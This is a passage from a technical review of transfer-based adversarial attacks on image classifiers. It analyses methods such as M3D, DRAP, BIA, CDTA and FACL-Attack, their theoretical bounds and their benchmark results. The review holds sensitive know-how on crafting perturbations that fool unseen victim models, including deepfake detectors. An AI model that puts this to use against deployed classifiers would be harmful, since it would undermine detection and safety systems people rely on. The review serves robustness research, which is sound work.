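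M3D uses the absolute difference between probabilities, which that study did not analyse. The gradient of this loss is small when both surrogates confidently predict the same class. Suppose both give class t a probability of about 0.999. To create disagreement, one of them must lower its raw score for t, but L_dis then changes at a rate of only about 0.002 per unit of score, compared with about 0.999 for the loss of Marchant and colleagues. Once the generator has fooled both surrogates, training could therefore do little to make them disagree, even if models that disagree exist nearby.

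### What the ablation supports

M3D can still be a good attack despite these problems, because the generator can learn from disagreement even when the maximum disagreement is unknown. Zhao and colleagues tested how much disagreement contributes by training generators in three ways, always with ResNet-50 surrogates. SIN is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures with altered artistic styles, which makes it rely more on shape than texture.

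| Training | VGG-19 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | ResNet-152 (%) | WRN-50-2 (%) | SIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed surrogate | 71.26 | 81.73 | 78.36 | 78.88 | 24.18 |
| Two trainable surrogates, no disagreement term | 76.86 | 85.07 | 79.51 | 80.19 | 31.48 |
| Full M3D | 92.41 | 94.39 | 93.85 | 93.87 | 65.36 |

Most of the gain came from the disagreement term. Going from one fixed surrogate to two trainable ones raised average success against the four ordinary victims by 2.9 percentage points, and adding the disagreement term raised it by another 13.2. Against SIN, the gains were 7.3 and 33.9 points.

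The comparison is less informative about ensembles in general. If the surrogates in the middle row started like those of the full method, they were nearly the same network, and nothing in their training pushed them apart. A fairer baseline would attack two independently trained networks, or two with different architectures. The ablation also adds the disagreement term to both the surrogates' and the generator's objectives, so it can't show whether the gain comes from surrogates that keep moving apart or from a generator explicitly trained to make them agree.

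The surrogates may also become slightly robust. Once the generator has fooled both, they can increase their disagreement only if at least one becomes less confident in class t. This resembles adversarial training, except that nothing rewards the surrogate for returning to the correct class. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates produced more damaging examples for ordinary victims, so some of M3D's gain could have the same cause. One test would be to train the generator against a single surrogate that resists class t. If this worked as well as M3D, it would suggest that the resistance matters more than the disagreement.

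The ablation is good evidence that the disagreement term improves targeted transfer from ResNet-50 to other convolutional networks that were not adversarially trained, whatever the mechanism. The ablation does not include vision transformers or adversarially trained victims.

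## Treating the victim as a draw from a distribution of models

The framework of Zheng and colleagues averages over models, whereas the bound behind M3D covers the worst pair of models in a class. The attacker's surrogates come from one distribution of trained networks, P_S, and the possible victims come from another, P_V. The networks within each distribution may differ in architecture, training method and random seed.

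For an adversarial image x′, let ℓ_w(x′) be the attack's loss on model w, on a scale from 0 (best for the attacker) to 1. The simplest version is 0 if the image fools the model and 1 if it doesn't. The surrogate risk and victim risk are the average losses over the two distributions:

$$R_S(x')=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_S}\big[\ell_w(x')\big],\qquad R_V(x')=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_V}\big[\ell_w(x')\big]$$

With the 0–1 loss, R_V is the share of possible victims that the image fails to fool. It splits into two parts:

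$$R_V(x')=R_S(x')+\big[R_V(x')-R_S(x')\big]$$

An attack on the surrogates reduces the first part, but the second part, the transfer gap, may stay the same or even grow. Standard learning theory would leave out this gap because it assumes that new models come from the same distribution as the old ones. Zheng and colleagues reject that assumption for surrogates and victims.

A low average is a weaker guarantee than a low worst case. If R_V is 0.1, the image fails to fool one in ten possible victims, and the attacker's actual victim may be among them.

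### Comparing models only on successful attacks

Zheng and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions with φ-divergences, a family that includes total variation, the KL divergence and the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. One way to compute a φ-divergence is to search over all functions of a model for the one that best separates the two distributions.

Applied to whole networks, such a divergence is far too strict. A distribution of ResNets and a distribution of vision transformers have no members in common, so their total variation is 1 even if the same images fool both. The adversarial model discrepancy therefore searches only over functions of the form "the loss on image x′". It also considers only images that already work on the surrogates:

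$$A_r=\{x' \text{ within the perturbation budget}: R_S(x')\le r\}$$

The general definition is

$$D_r=\sup_{x'\in A_r,\;t\in\mathbb{R}}\Big\{t\,R_V(x')-\inf_{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_S}\big[\varphi^*(t\,\ell_w(x')+\alpha)\big]-\alpha\Big)\Big\}$$

Here φ is the convex function that defines the divergence, and φ* is its conjugate, φ*(s) = sup_u [su − φ(u)]. The formulas for the three special cases are much simpler.

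The restriction to A_r comes from work on localized discrepancies in domain adaptation, which compares two data distributions using only classifiers that already do well on the source. Here the distributions are over models, and adversarial images take the place of classifiers. The restriction helps because it excludes images that an attacker who sees only the surrogates would never choose. For example, an image that fools 20% of surrogates and 90% of victims separates the two groups widely, but its surrogate risk is 0.8, so setting r to 0.1 excludes it.

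For suitable constants c₁ and c₂, the transfer gap of every image in A_r then satisfies

$$R_V(x')-R_S(x')\le \frac{D_r}{c_1}+c_2\,r$$

### What the three versions add

The table gives the discrepancy for a single image. D_r is the largest discrepancy over A_r. Var_S is the variance of the loss across surrogates.

| Divergence | Discrepancy for one image | Conditions on the constants |
|---|---|---|
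| Total variation | $\lvert R_V-R_S\rvert$ | 0 < c₁ ≤ 1, c₂ = 0 |
| KL | $\sup_t\{t R_V-\ln \mathbb{E}_{P_S}[e^{t\ell}]\}$ | c₁ > 0, c₂ ≥ (e^{c₁} − 1 − c₁)/c₁ |
| χ² | $(R_V-R_S)^2/\mathrm{Var}_S(\ell)$ | c₁ > 0, c₂ ≥ c₁Var_S(ℓ)/(4R_S) |

With total variation, the best choice is c₁ = 1, and the bound becomes

$$R_V(x')-R_S(x')\le \sup_{z\in A_r}\big\lvert R_V(z)-R_S(z)\big\rvert$$

This almost restates the definition. The image x′ is in A_r, so its gap can't exceed the largest gap in A_r.

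The other two versions let the attacker reduce the weight on the discrepancy by accepting a larger multiple of r. For KL, the weight is about 0.8 when c₂ = 1 and 5.3 when c₂ = 0.1. For χ², c₂ = 1 allows a weight of 0.25. Even with a lower weight, neither version can give a limit below the largest transfer gap in A_r, which total variation already measures directly, because the right-hand side is the same for every image in the set and has to cover the one with the largest gap.

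The KL and χ² versions are more useful as guides to which differences between surrogates and victims are dangerous. Suppose 30% of victims resist an image. With the 0–1 loss, the image's discrepancy depends on how many surrogates also resist it:

| Surrogates that resist | Total variation | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.78 | 8.5 |
| 0% | 0.30 | infinite | infinite |

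KL divergence is large when the surrogate distribution leaves out a kind of behaviour common among victims, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that an attacker should combine surrogates of several different types. The last row shows a drawback. The attacker wants an image that fools every surrogate, but such an image makes both bounds infinite if even a few victims resist it.

The χ² discrepancy has the surrogates' variance in its denominator, which Zheng and colleagues take as a reason to vary the surrogates within each type as well. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the same variance appears in the condition on c₂. If one image determines both terms of the bound and its surrogate risk equals r, the bound is

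$$\frac{(R_V-R_S)^2}{c_1\mathrm{Var}_S}+\frac{c_1\mathrm{Var}_S}{4}$$

With the best choice of c₁, this equals the transfer gap and the variance cancels. Varied surrogates may still help, but only experiments can establish that.

### The combined bound and its size

An attacker has only a finite number of surrogates, K, and can measure only their average loss, written R̂_S. The full bound accounts for this with two further terms. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of surrogates,

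$$R_V(x')\le \hat R_S(x')+\Big[\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x'+e)-\hat R_S(x')\Big]+\frac{D_r}{c_1}+c_2r+\Omega_K$$

| Term | Meaning | Can the attacker measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| R̂_S(x′) | Average loss on the K surrogates | Yes |
| Square bracket | Sharpness: how much worse the attack can get within a distance ρ of x′ | Approximately, by searching for the worst point |
| D_r/c₁ | Difference between surrogates and victims on successful attacks | No |
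| c₂r | Cost of giving the discrepancy less weight | Approximately, because r must be at least the true surrogate risk |
| Ω_K | Allowance for having only K surrogates | Yes |

The sharpness term is the theoretical case for looking for flat regions of the loss, where small further changes to the image do little harm to the attack. The sampling term for images with d pixel values is

$$\Omega_K=\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\ln K/d}\big)^2\Big)+\ln\frac K\delta+\text{lower-order terms}}{2(K-1)}}$$

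Zheng and colleagues define the budget ε as a cap on the change to each pixel value, but ρ as a cap on the overall length of a change. The most favourable reading treats both as lengths. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528. With ten surrogates, ε equal to ρ, and δ = 0.05, the first part of the numerator is about 52,460 and the denominator is 18. Leaving out the lower-order terms, Ω_K is about 54, so the bound is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

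This gets worse under the less favourable reading, in which ε caps the change to each pixel value. The perturbation can then have an overall length of up to ε√d, or about 388ε. If ρ has the same numerical value as ε, converting the cap to a length raises Ω_K to about 223.

Collecting more surrogates doesn't solve the problem in practice, because even on the favourable reading Ω_K falls below 1 only with about 26,000 independent surrogates. Increasing ρ is the alternative, but with ten surrogates it would have to be at least 77 times the budget. The sharpness term would then cover images that look nothing like the original, and the attack would fail on many of them.

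An attacker can therefore use the bound as a guide to what to aim for, but not to certify that a particular image will transfer. Even without the sampling term, the attacker would need to know the discrepancy, which depends on unknown victims. Zheng and colleagues accept that the discrepancy is intractable and use it only for intuition about how to choose surrogates. A tester with a representative set of victims could estimate it, but could also test the image on those victims directly.

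### How DRAP works

DRAP uses the two ideas drawn from the bound, varied surrogates and flat regions. To get varied surrogates, Zheng and colleagues start with five pretrained networks: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network with some design features of transformers), a ViT-B, and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and of a transformer called XCiT-S. They fine-tune each for 40 epochs at a fairly high constant learning rate and save a copy after every epoch, which gives 200 surrogates of four broad types, with some variety within each type.

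For flatness, DRAP solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{\lVert e_k\rVert_\infty\le\rho}\ell_k(x'+e_k)$$

The attack visits the 200 surrogates one at a time and does the following at each:

1. Starting from the current image, take five small steps that make the attack less successful on this surrogate. The result is a "reverse" perturbation, e_k.
2. Compute the surrogate's gradient at that worse point and add it to the momentum.
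3. Return to the current image, move it one step in the improved direction, and keep it within the perturbation budget.

The first 25 updates skip the reverse perturbation, because looking for flat regions too early slows the attack. RAP, an older attack by some of the same researchers, also uses a reverse perturbation but applies the same one to all the surrogates. Zheng and colleagues argue that a shared perturbation is a poor compromise when the surrogates have different weak points.

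The theory assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but DRAP's optimisation uses the negative cross-entropy for untargeted attacks, which isn't limited to that range. DRAP also limits each reverse perturbation pixel by pixel, whereas the theory limits its overall length. Copies saved during one training run are not the independent draws the theory assumes. Even if they were, the sampling term would be about 15 for 200 surrogates and the 299 by 299 images in the experiments, well above the theory's maximum loss of 1.

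### Which part of DRAP does the work?

Zheng and colleagues compared DRAP with 23 other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and 31 victims. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 4/255. The table gives untargeted success rates for some of the attacks, averaged over the victims of each type. SIA applies random transformations to different regions of the picture, and CWA targets weaknesses that all the surrogates share.

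| Attack | Convolutional (%) | Transformer-type (%) | Robust convolutional (%) | Robust transformer-type (%) | All victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.1 | 23.2 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 30.1 |
| RAP | 45.2 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 25.4 |
| CWA | 59.6 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| SIA | 82.9 | 49.2 | 17.5 | 12.8 | 45.1 |
| DRAP without flatness | 77.7 | 36.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 43.6 |
| DRAP | 80.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 20.2 | 46.2 |

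DRAP had the highest overall average, but it beat SIA by only 1.1 percentage points, and SIA did better against ordinary victims. DRAP led by more in targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, averaging 43.5% to SIA's 29.4%. Adding DRAP to SIA also raised SIA's untargeted average from 45.1% to 51.1%.

The other attacks in the table used only the five pretrained networks, while DRAP used 200 fine-tuned copies, so its advantage can't be credited to the search for flat regions alone. Removing that search lowered DRAP's score by about 2.5 points on average. The drop was 6.3 points against ordinary transformer-type victims but only 0.2 against robust ones. When DRAP was combined with other attacks that transform the input, the search added 1.1 to 2.2 points.

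The surrogates seem to matter much more. RAP averaged 25.4% on the five pretrained networks, while a version adapted to the 200 surrogates averaged 43.9%. The adapted version was barely better than DRAP without the search for flatness, which supports the argument against sharing one reverse perturbation. However, it beat DRAP against ordinary transformer-type victims, 47.0% to 42.6%.

Another experiment removed one type of surrogate completely and measured success against victims of the same type:

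| Type removed | Success with all types (%) | Success after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80.3 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary transformer-type | 42.6 | 35.2 |
| Robust convolutional | 24.9 | 23.7 |
| Robust transformer-type | 20.2 | 16.6 |

The first drop is partly because that type includes two of the five original networks. The second drop is small, perhaps because ConvNeXt-T stays in the set and covers some of what a transformer would contribute. In a separate test, using ConvNeXt-T as the only ordinary surrogate did about as well as using separate convolutional and transformer surrogates. Removing half the surrogates of a type had little effect, so including a type seems to matter more than the number of surrogates of that type.

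These results fit the idea that surrogates should cover the kinds of models the victim might be. They also show how much the main results depend on the choice of victims, since all 31 belong to the same four types as the surrogates. DRAP succeeded less often against types that had been removed from its surrogates, but it still beat five other attacks against them.

The extra surrogates add little computation to each attack. By a simple count, DRAP's 200 updates need 1,075 gradients of single networks, compared with 1,000 for 200 steps of I-FGSM on five networks. DRAP also used about 42% less peak GPU memory than MI-FGSM, because it keeps only one surrogate's gradient computation in memory at a time. Most of the added computation and storage comes before the attack, from fine-tuning five networks for 40 epochs each and storing 200 copies.

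### Bayesian surrogates

A cheaper way to obtain many surrogates is to vary the weights of one network. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, treat the weights as uncertain, as Bayesian statistics does, and give them a normal distribution around their trained values ŵ:

$$w\sim\mathcal N(\hat w,\sigma^2 I)$$

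The attack draws new weights at every step and raises the average loss over the networks it has drawn, so it never faces quite the same surrogate twice. If σ is too small, the surrogates are nearly identical, and if it is too large, they classify badly. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network so that even unfavourable nearby weights still work:

$$\min_{\hat w}\;\max_{\Delta w}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(x_i,y_i,\hat w+\Delta w)$$

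The maximum is over changes Δw that are reasonably likely under the normal distribution. This fine-tuning searches for a flat region in weight space, whereas DRAP searches for one in image space. A final version, based on the existing method SWAG, also estimates from the training run which directions the weights should vary in.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 4/255, average success over six other convolutional networks was as follows:

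| Surrogate | FGSM (%) | I-FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 30.51 | 43.06 |
| Random weights around it | 36.22 | 57.36 |
| Random weights after fine-tuning | 47.00 | 78.98 |
| Random weights with learned directions | 50.74 | 83.38 |

Random variation alone added 14.3 points to I-FGSM, and fine-tuning added another 21.6. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from a smoother surrogate rather than a better range of surrogates, since smoothness alone improves transfer. On ImageNet, the full method's average success rate was roughly 19 points higher than that of the best earlier attacks.

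Li and colleagues motivate their method by supposing that all models trained for a task, including the victims, follow a common distribution. Zheng and colleagues reject this assumption. In their terms, random weights add variety within one type of surrogate but can't add another type. The CIFAR-10 results, which include no transformer victims, are consistent with this limit. With I-FGSM, the attack success rate on the hardest victim, a PyramidNet, rose from 12.70% to 48.93% but remained far below the rates on the other victims.

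Both methods use the weights that a network passes through during training. SWAG fits a normal distribution to these weights, while DRAP saves some of them and attacks them directly. DRAP's main addition is to do this for several types of network.

### Flatness on a single surrogate

Other researchers keep one surrogate and try to measure flatness better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that an attack can settle in an area that looks flat close to the image but has sharp changes in the loss just beyond. They combine two measures over a neighbourhood of radius ξ, where ℓ_S is the attack's loss on the surrogate:

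$$\Psi_0=\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\xi}\big[\ell_S(x'+e)-\ell_S(x')\big],\qquad \Psi_1=\xi\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\xi}\lVert\nabla \ell_S(x'+e)\rVert$$

Ψ₀ is the largest rise in the loss and Ψ₁ is based on the steepest gradient. Their bound on the victim's average loss near x′ is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell_V(x'+e)\big]\le \ell_S(x')+\beta\Psi_0+(1-\beta)\Psi_1+B$$

where β is between 0 and 1, and B is the largest difference between the two models' losses in the neighbourhood. Like the discrepancy, B depends on the unknown victim, and the method does nothing to reduce it.

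The bound also gives no reason to combine the two measures. The loss can't rise by more than the steepest gradient times the distance, so Ψ₀ is never larger than Ψ₁, and the bound is always tightest with β = 1, which uses Ψ₀ alone. Zhang and colleagues got their best experimental results with an intermediate β, which the bound doesn't explain.

Their algorithm is further still from the theory. For each sampled point near the image, it computes gradients there and at three further points nearby. An early version that used the extra gradients only to estimate flatness could end up moving in the wrong direction, so the final version adds all four gradients together:

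$$g_0+g_1+g_2+g_3+\lambda\big[\beta(g_1-g_0)+(1-\beta)(g_3-g_2)\big]$$

The default λ is about 0.003, so the flatness term hardly changes the sum. Most of the benefit probably comes from averaging gradients over more points, which may itself favour flat regions, but the ablation doesn't establish this. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, the flatness component raised success against ViT-B from 46.0% to 54.3% but increased the time per image from 0.62 to 2.34 seconds. A fairer baseline would use the same time per image for more ordinary samples.

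Zhang and colleagues tested the full method against six earlier attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fooled ResNet-50 89.9% of the time and ViT-B 56.7% of the time. PGN, an earlier attack that penalises large gradients, reached 85.6% and 50.7%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the method fooled ViT-B 48.7% of the time, only one point above PGN. They list the difference between convolutional networks and transformers as a limitation of their method. In DRAP's ablation, the search for flat regions helped most against ordinary transformer-type victims, but the surrogates in that test already included a transformer.

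## When surrogate and victim were trained on different kinds of data

The surrogates and victims in DRAP's tests differed in architecture and training method, but all classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An attacker's victim might instead identify bird species, car models or diseases on chest X-rays, while the attacker has only a classifier trained on everyday photographs. With enough queries, the attacker could distil the victim using synthetic images, but without queries the attack has to rely on the everyday photographs.

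A surrogate of this kind can fail because its labels don't match the victim's. An image that raises the surrogate's loss by making it confuse two ImageNet classes may not change which of 200 bird species the victim predicts. The inputs also differ. Images in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, are 32 by 32 pixels and have about half the contrast of ImageNet images. Features that help distinguish dog breeds may also be of little use for reading house numbers.

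### How much of the gap comes from the data?

A victim trained on different data often has a different architecture too, so a failed attack doesn't show which difference caused the failure. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tried to separate the two effects using five detectors of faked faces. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time when they attacked a detector directly and 89.8% when they transferred the examples to a different detector. On pictures from a second dataset, the success rates were 65.1% for direct attacks and 66.7% for transferred ones.

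The change of pictures therefore mattered more than the change of detector. But Serrano and colleagues trained all five detectors on the first dataset, so surrogate and victim never differed in their training data. The 65.1% comes from attacks computed on the victim itself, so it shows that an attack can work less well on unfamiliar pictures, rather than that it transfers poorly.

A more useful comparison keeps the surrogate and the victim's architecture fixed and changes only the victim's data. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) report results that allow this comparison for a VGG-16 surrogate and ResNet-50 victims. Both papers test the Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) and the older CDA. Both methods train a generator on ImageNet, but CDA attacks the surrogate's class predictions, while BIA attacks its internal features. The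 table shows the victim's accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The perturbation budget was 10/255.

| Victim's data | No attack (%) | CDA (%) | BIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.61 | 36.27 | 25.36 |
| Birds | 87.35 | 69.69 | 32.74 |
| Cars | 94.35 | 75.94 | 39.61 |
| Aircraft | 92.23 | 71.53 | 28.92 |

CDA, which attacks class predictions, removed about half of the victim's accuracy on ImageNet but only about a fifth on the other datasets. BIA, which attacks features, removed between 58% and 69% on all four. The difference in training data therefore greatly weakened CDA but had little effect on BIA.

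However, the comparison may make BIA look more effective than it is. The bird, car and aircraft datasets each have only about 6,000 to 8,000 training pictures, so those victims probably started from ImageNet weights, as is usual with so little data. They would then share more features with the surrogate than a victim trained from scratch would.

### Disrupting features instead of class predictions

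BIA's generator learns to change the surrogate's features at a middle layer, written f(x), by minimising the cosine similarity between the features of the clean picture x and those of the adversarial picture x′:

$$L_{\mathrm{BIA}}=\cos\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues chose a middle layer because the features there are more general than the class scores at the end. The generator trains for one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures. It can then turn a picture from any dataset into an adversarial example in one step.

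One variant tries to narrow the gap from the data side. A network normally subtracts ImageNet's average pixel value from its input and divides by the standard deviation σ, which is about 0.23. During the generator's training, the variant replaces these constants with random ones, μ′ and σ′:

$$\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'},\qquad \mu'\sim\mathcal N(0.50,\,0.08),\quad \sigma'\sim\mathcal N(0.75,\,0.08)$$

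This random normalisation is meant to imitate other data distributions. But σ′ is always far above 0.23, so the surrogate receives images with about 30% of their usual contrast, and that contrast varies by only about a tenth from draw to draw. Much of the benefit may come from the low contrast rather than the randomness.

The other variant works on the model side. Some of the surrogate's feature maps pick out the object in an unfamiliar picture, but others respond mainly to something else. Averaging all C maps gives a more reliable guide to where the object is:

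$$A=\frac{1}{C}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{C}f_i(x)\Big|$$

The generator then minimises the same cosine similarity after multiplying both sets of features by A, which concentrates the attack on the object. For one picture of a car, the averaged map from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet looked much like the map from a network trained on cars.

The next table gives accuracy after attacks from a VGG-16 surrogate. The last row averages nine victims, three for each of the specialised datasets.

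| Victim's data | No attack (%) | CDA (%) | BIA (%) | BIA with attention (%) | BIA with random normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78 | 66.41 | 57.38 | 55.16 | 52.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27 | 32.37 | 22.47 | 21.71 | 20.82 |
| STL-10 | 77.59 | 72.91 | 69.45 | 70.00 | 67.55 |
| SVHN | 96.03 | 92.17 | 90.44 | 91.76 | 88.03 |
| Birds, cars and aircraft | 90.85 | 69.94 | 51.07 | 40.65 | 43.17 |

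Attention helped most on birds, cars and aircraft, where a single object usually fills much of the picture. On the other four datasets, attention slightly weakened the average attack from three of the four surrogates tested. Random normalisation strengthened the average attack from all four surrogates.

The street-number classifier lost at most 8 points. This is the clearest example here of a data gap that attacking features doesn't close, perhaps because digits have so little in common with the objects in ImageNet.

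The choice of surrogate mattered at least as much as the variants. Plain BIA cut average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft to 29.23% with a DenseNet-169 surrogate, compared with 51.07% with VGG-16. On the other four datasets, the attack was weaker with DenseNet-169, leaving accuracy at 66.73% compared with 59.94% with VGG-16. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's data couldn't tell which surrogate to use.

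These tests also don't show whether the attacks work on victim models trained on medical data. CDA's test with medical data used a surrogate and generator trained on chest X-rays to attack ImageNet victims. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as better than random noise but only moderate.

### A surrogate trained without labels

BIA avoids the surrogate's class scores, but its surrogate still learned its features in order to separate ImageNet's classes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, train a surrogate without any labels. They make two altered copies of each picture, x₁ and x₂, by random cropping, flipping and blurring, and train the network h to give them similar outputs. A small extra network p predicts one output from the other, and training maximises

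$$\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(p(h(x_1)),\,h(x_2)\big)+\cos\big(p(h(x_2)),\,h(x_1)\big)\Big]$$

Each update treats the second vector in each pair as a constant. The method is a form of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture.

Standard training of this kind produced only mediocre attacks. Li and colleagues blame alterations that upset the balance between shape and texture. They dropped the alterations that strongly change colour, such as conversion to greyscale. They also added a layer that removes fine detail from the input, and used it only during training.

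The attack then pushes the picture's features away from their original values at several layers l, and does the same to the final output:

$$\max_{x'}\;\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h_l(x')-h_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert_2}-\cos\big(h(x),h(x')\big)$$

CDTA computes each adversarial example step by step, without a generator. It applies a random crop, padding or resizing at every step, and smooths the resulting change. The table gives untargeted success rates, averaged over four victims for each dataset.

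| Victim's data | MI-FGSM (%) | TI-DIM (%) | BIA with attention (%) | CDA (%) | CDTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 35.2 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 83.8 |
| Flowers | 16.8 | 15.6 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Birds | 18.3 | 49.5 | 41.3 | 57.4 | 81.7 |
| Food | 44.7 | 73.3 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 94.3 |

CDTA beat the best earlier method by an average of 11.45 percentage points, but some of that lead may come from the attack procedure rather than the new surrogate. CDTA also uses the random transformations and smoothing that TI-DIM adds to MI-FGSM, and on comic books these additions alone doubled MI-FGSM's success rate.

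The older methods also rank differently across studies. CDA beat both variants of BIA on all four datasets here, but did worse than BIA on every dataset in Zhang and colleagues' tests with VGG-16. The studies used different datasets and victims, and each team ran its own baselines, so neither ranking is reliable for a new victim.

### Changing pictures in the frequency domain

FACL-Attack keeps BIA's generator and adds an idea about which frequencies in a picture vary between datasets. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad variations in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Yang, Jeong and Yoon assume that the middle frequencies carry information common to many datasets, and that the lowest and highest are more specific to each dataset.

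The method first adds random noise to each training picture. It then multiplies the low and high frequencies by random numbers between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ and leaves the middle ones alone. The loss also treats the bands differently. Write z_m for the surrogate's features when its input contains only the middle frequencies, and z_lh for its features when the input contains only the others. A prime marks the adversarial picture. The added loss is

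$$L_{\mathrm{FACL}}=\cos(z_m,z_m')-\cos(z_{lh},z_{lh}')$$

Minimising it changes the features from the middle frequencies and preserves the rest, so the generator can't succeed by disturbing only dataset-specific detail.

With a VGG-16 surrogate and a budget of 10/255, average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft fell from 51.07% under plain BIA to 46.24% with the randomisation, 45.36% with the new loss and 44.05% with both. Yang, Jeong and Yoon compared FACL-Attack with plain BIA and three older attacks, but not with BIA's two variants, for which Zhang and colleagues had already reported 40.65% and 43.17% in the same setting. FACL-Attack therefore improves on plain BIA but not on its best published version.

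The explanation for the randomisation is also doubtful. The default ρ is 0.01, so the low and high frequencies change by at most 1%. The noise has a standard deviation of 8, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, and affects all frequencies equally, including the middle ones that the method is supposed to preserve. Most of the variety in the training images must come from this noise. Testing the noise alone would show how much the choice of frequencies adds.

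Datasets of birds, cars and aircraft have since become a common test. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) and *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) both use them. The latter follows CDTA in attacking features learned without labels. *NAT* (2025) trains a separate generator for each of many surrogate neurons and uses up to 40 of these generators against one victim, so its results with 40 attempts aren't directly comparable with those of single-attempt attacks.

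### Choosing the victim's answer without sharing its labels

In a targeted attack across datasets, the surrogate may not have the class that the attacker wants. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues replace the missing class with a related one, which they call a proxy.

To find proxies for the victim's classes, the attacker sends their own pictures to the victim and records its top class for each. If the victim labels many lizards as snakes, lizard is a good proxy for snake. The attacker then alters a picture so that the surrogate classifies it as a lizard, hoping that the victim will classify it as a snake.

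They divided 30 broad ImageNet categories into two sets of 15, and trained the surrogates on one set and six victims on the other. The attacks used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. One attack, in the style of MI-FGSM, raised the surrogates' predicted probability of the proxy class. The other, FDA, made the features at several layers resemble those of the proxy class and differ from those of the original image.

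| Proxy → chosen class | Output attack (targeted success, %) | FDA (targeted success, %) | FDA (any wrong label, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle → large vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| Lizard → snake | 12.3 | 56.5 | 69.8 |
| Insect → beetle | 8.1 | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| Spider → beetle | 2.5 | 5.7 | 45.9 |
| Boat → large vehicle | 1.1 | 2.1 | 59.9 |

Attacking features again worked far better than attacking outputs. The last two rows show that a good proxy isn't enough, because the victim also often gave the chosen label to clean pictures of spiders and boats. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong correspondence between classes is probably necessary for their method but not sufficient. Success also depended on the starting picture. The attack from lizard to snake succeeded for 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures.

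Both sets of categories came from ImageNet, so this experiment mainly tests a difference in labels. A second experiment used victims trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. FDA's targeted success averages 43.7% across eight pairs in which the chosen class also exists in ImageNet, such as "shoe shop", and 26.4% across twelve pairs without a shared class. Success in the second group ranges from 6.6% for hot springs to 59.5% for campsites.

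The method needs only hard labels, but it may need many of them. For Places365, the researchers ran the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set through one of the victims. An attacker might avoid these queries by guessing the correspondences, since most were intuitive and changed little between victim architectures.

### Using an example picture as the target

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, avoid proxies with a method called CD-MTA. Its generator receives the picture to be changed, x, and an example picture of the chosen class, x_t. It learns to make the features of the adversarial picture x′ resemble those of the example:

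$$L=10\,\big[1-\cos\big(f(x'),f(x_t)\big)\big]+\big[1-\cos\big(E(x'),E(x_t)\big)\big]$$

Here f gives the surrogate's features at a middle layer, and E is the generator's image encoder. Neither term includes a class label, so one generator can target any class for which the attacker has an image. M3D needs a separate generator for each class.

Gonçalves and colleagues also criticise earlier claims that targeted attacks worked across datasets. TTP, the method that M3D improved on, trained its generators with pictures from the victim's dataset, and other attacks used a surrogate trained on that dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues call this data leakage, because the attacker in such a test isn't supposed to have that information.

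CD-MTA was trained on 200 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates with a ResNet-50 surrogate, averaged over all target classes. GAKer and CGNC are earlier attacks that can also target many classes with one generator. The second column gives the average for a victim that always gave the same answer, whatever the target class.

| Victim's data | Constant answer (%) | GAKer (%) | CGNC (%) | CD-MTA (%) |
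|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 10 classes | 10 | 2.00 | 9.87 | 19.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 10 | 3.60 | 9.86 | 11.76 |
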